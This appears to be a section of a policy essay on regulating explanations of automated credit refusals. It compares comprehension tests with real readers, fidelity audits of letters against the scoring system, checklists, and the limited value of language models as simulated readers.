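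In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of automated plans for non-experts, experts in the field and AI experts. Participants asked to identify the audience for each explanation were right 49.8% of the time in a construction example and 62.4% in an agricultural one. In the construction example, they recognised only 36.7% of the explanations meant for non-experts. Recognising the intended audience isn't the same as understanding the text, but the result suggests that asking a model for a "simple version" doesn't guarantee one, so each version needs to be tested with its own readers.

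It also seems better to give every reader all the layers than to assign each reader to one. The European Commission's leaflet guideline lets companies print information for doctors on a tear-off part, which is removed before the patient gets the leaflet. If a lender removed page 2 in the same way, refused applicants who can add up points would not get to see it.

### Checking that the versions agree

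Several versions of an explanation can contradict one another. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit scoring system and had a small language model turn its feature attributions into prose. In one case they examined closely, an applicant earning $92,000 had asked for a loan of $92,000, and the system put the risk of default at 94%. The size of the loan was by far the biggest reason. The model's text omitted the loan size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, all of which had slightly lowered it. The text read well and would have passed a casual review.

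One case doesn't show how often this happens, and the model was tiny by current standards. But the researchers' remedy is cheap. For each text, a program checks three things:

- **Membership:** the text names only factors that the system's explanation contains.
- **Direction:** if the text says a factor raised the risk, it did.
- **Coverage:** the text names the most important factor.

The same checks can compare a letter with a points table, but they would not be enough. The misleading letter from the section on checklists would pass them all, because it named the right factors and described each one correctly. But it wrongly suggested that the applicant should apply again once her income had risen.

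To catch that, the lender has to run the letter's advice through the system. A program would raise the applicant's income, change nothing else, get 47 points and reject the letter. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows why this matters whenever there is more than one ground for refusal. In its example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has too much in savings and owns a home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model correctly explains that the family's assets are over the limit. If the family brings them under the limit and reapplies, it is refused again because it owns a home.

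The invented lender could do the same to an applicant who has two collection accounts, earns £40,000 a year, uses 40% of her credit and scores 12. It could truthfully tell her, "We refused you because of your account with the phone company," but without that account she would still have only 37 points.

As a last check, any test question that readers can answer from either of two versions must have the same right answer in both. If readers of the letter and readers of the points table reliably give different answers about the £80,000 salary, one of the texts is wrong or misleading.

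### Letters that a language model writes afresh

So far the lender has sent a fixed letter with a few details filled in. If a language model writes each letter from scratch, each of the 400 test readers gets a different one, and a good result shows only that most letters work for most people. Suppose 2% of the letters give false reasons. About eight of the 400 test letters would then be false, far too few to make the lender fail the test, and readers couldn't tell that the reasons were false. A lender that refuses 50,000 people a year would send 1,000 false letters.

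Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Arunkumar V had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, some from US benefit programmes and some from computer access control. When a request had failed on several grounds, the five strongest commercial models named enough of them for a fix to be possible in 92–99% of cases. With four or more grounds, the average was 84%. Naming enough grounds doesn't ensure good advice. Arunkumar V also asked 13 models, most of them small, to address the person directly, then made exactly the changes they proposed. The request succeeded in only 8–56% of cases, depending on the model.

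Checking whether the stated reasons are correct hardly helps to identify failed explanations, because they mostly give correct reasons. When one language model acting as a judge rated explanations on whether their reasons were correct, it rated a working explanation above a failing one only 62% of the time, where chance would be 50%. When it rated them on whether acting on the explanation would succeed, the figure rose to 97%. A lender doesn't need a judge for this, since it can run its own system to find out.

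So a lender that insists on generated letters should check each one automatically before sending it, and send the fixed template letter instead if a check fails, as Pratama and Tseng recommend. It should also run comprehension tests on a sample of the letters. For a system as simple as the invented lender's, generating letters with a model seems to add little. Arunkumar V concludes that explanations of such decisions should come from the decision rule itself. A template does this at almost no cost.

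### Systems that change after the test

The European Commission requires, in principle, a new consultation when a company makes significant changes to a drug's leaflet. That rule works because the drug stays the same, but a similar rule for lenders would miss cases where a lender changes its system without changing the letter explaining its decisions.

Suppose it cuts the penalty for a collection account from 25 points to 20. The applicant now scores 42. With an income of £60,000 she would score 52, and if she paid off her cards she would score exactly 50. Either change would now get her the loan, so the letter's third sentence is now false, although its wording hasn't changed. The 400 volunteers who understood that sentence perfectly would all be wrong about what would get her the loan.

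The rule should therefore make the lender check every claim in the letter, and every right answer in the test, against each new version of the system. If they all still hold, the old test results stand. If a claim becomes false, the lender rewrites it and tests the new wording on people. For a points table, a computer can do the check in seconds. For a system that the lender retrains every night, the check would have to be automatic, and the lender would also need to keep each old version so that an auditor can reproduce past scores.

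### Easy questions

Drug companies write the questions for their own leaflet tests, so they have an incentive to write easy ones. Under the illustrative rule, the regulator would instead write the questions or draw them from a large collection that lenders can't see in advance.

The lender can also test the questions by showing some readers the letter without the crucial sentence. If they answer nearly as well as the others, the question measures common sense or luck, and the regulator should reject it. "Did the lender approve the loan?" would fail this check, while the question about £80,000 probably wouldn't. About 32 readers for each version would usually be enough to detect a drop from 90% to 60%. Detecting small differences takes far more people. The FCA planned its experiment to detect a gap of 5 percentage points and needed 2,215 participants per version. A regulator can therefore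 identify useless questions with a small sample, but a lender will rarely be able to prove that its new wording is slightly clearer.

As with leaflets, a firm could also keep testing a letter until it passed by chance. If exactly 80% of people understand a letter, it has more than a one-in-three chance of reaching 170 out of 200 at least once in ten tests. Lenders should have to register every test before running it and report all the results.

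### Small lenders

Verheyden and colleagues paid their participants £9 an hour. At that rate, 20 minutes each from 400 participants would cost £1,200. A bank could easily afford this, but for a lender that refuses 50 people a year, it comes to £24 per refusal, not counting the cost of running the test and marking the answers. Weak readers are also harder to find through online panels. The European Commission suggests recruiting them in places such as community centres and older people's meeting points, which takes staff time.

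As with medicine leaflets, one test could cover several similar texts. A trade association could test a standard refusal letter, and small lenders could use it without further testing as long as it fit their systems. A lender with an unusual rule, such as a cap on income points, would have to test the sentence that explains it. The leaflet guideline similarly allows a company to run a consultation focused on one aspect of a leaflet. Many small lenders buy their scoring system, and for them the supplier is the obvious choice to do the testing.

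Every lender should have to check that its letters are true. A small firm can recalculate its scores as easily as a large one, unless its supplier keeps the scoring rule secret.

### Language models as stand-in readers

The cheapest option would be to replace the volunteers with language models. The most thorough study of this for AI explanations is *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026). It ran adapted versions of five earlier human experiments with 14 models and compared how the models and the people ranked the explanations. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the models averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.31 to 0.88.

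That is encouraging for someone choosing between two drafts. But three of the five experiments compared only three conditions, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of three lowers the figure to 0.5. Rankings were also least reliable when people's own results differed little between explanations. Most importantly for a pass mark, a ranking doesn't show how many people understood. Models could correctly prefer the better of two letters even if only 60% of applicants understood it and 50% understood the other. Kenny and colleagues expect stand-ins to complement tests with people, not replace them.

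Models are particularly bad at playing weak readers. Panda gave a 2026 Claude model the chart-reading test and told it to answer as someone who rarely sees charts and struggles with most of them. It got 75% right, the same score as when it was told to answer as a skilled professional. Real people averaged 65%. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models also can't suppress their knowledge when answering exam questions, and that larger models weren't reliably better. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), a model standing in for patients overestimated how well people understood long hospital discharge summaries. For one summary, 30% of people gave one of two answers that the model never gave.

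A lender that relied on simulated readers would therefore overestimate comprehension most in the group that the separate pass mark is meant to protect. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and also calls the simulated users unreliable proxies, though the task it studied was different: getting things done through an AI agent.

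Evidence that a simulation is realistic also needs scrutiny. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists how earlier papers validated their simulations. Some researchers asked people whether the answers seemed human, and others checked whether the model could predict the behaviour of participants it had no data on. Only the second kind of check is much use to a regulator, because a simulated applicant may seem convincingly confused but misunderstand different things than real applicants do.

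Simulated readers are useful before an explanation is tested on real people. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a model invents 50 people with different backgrounds, and researchers read its reasoning to see whether these invented people all interpret a question the same way. This could expose an ambiguous question before 400 real people answer it. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) adjusts its simulated readers to match results from real ones, uses them to score large numbers of science news articles, and leaves the final check to people. A lender could sensibly do the same with 20 drafts of a letter. Panda also accepts simulated readers for early design work but not for a final verdict.

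### What each kind of check can establish

The illustrative rule could replace part of a checklist. The ICO's guidance has firms tick a box to confirm that their account of the logic is easy to understand. A test result such as 170 out of 200 is better evidence of that. But the test didn't cover where the lender got its data, how it checked for bias or which version of the system made the decision. Most applicants would have no use for these details, though an auditor may need all of them years later, and a checklist is the practical way to make sure the lender has recorded them.

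The rule also leaned throughout on a fidelity audit, meaning a check of the explanation against the system itself.

| Check | What only this check can establish | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The lender has supplied or recorded everything required, including items no reader has needed yet | The source of the data and the version of the system are on file | Applicants think a pay rise would get them the loan |
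| Comprehension test | Real readers draw the right conclusions from the text | 170 of 200 weak readers can say what to do about a stranger's debt | The lender used a different rule from the one in the letter |
| Fidelity audit | The explanation matches what the system did | Two auditors reproduce 59 scores exactly | Nobody outside the audit team can follow the explanation |

The audit has to come first, because the test's correct answers come from the documented rule. A letter can pass all three checks even if the refusal was a mistake, because none of them tests whether the lender's rule is good.
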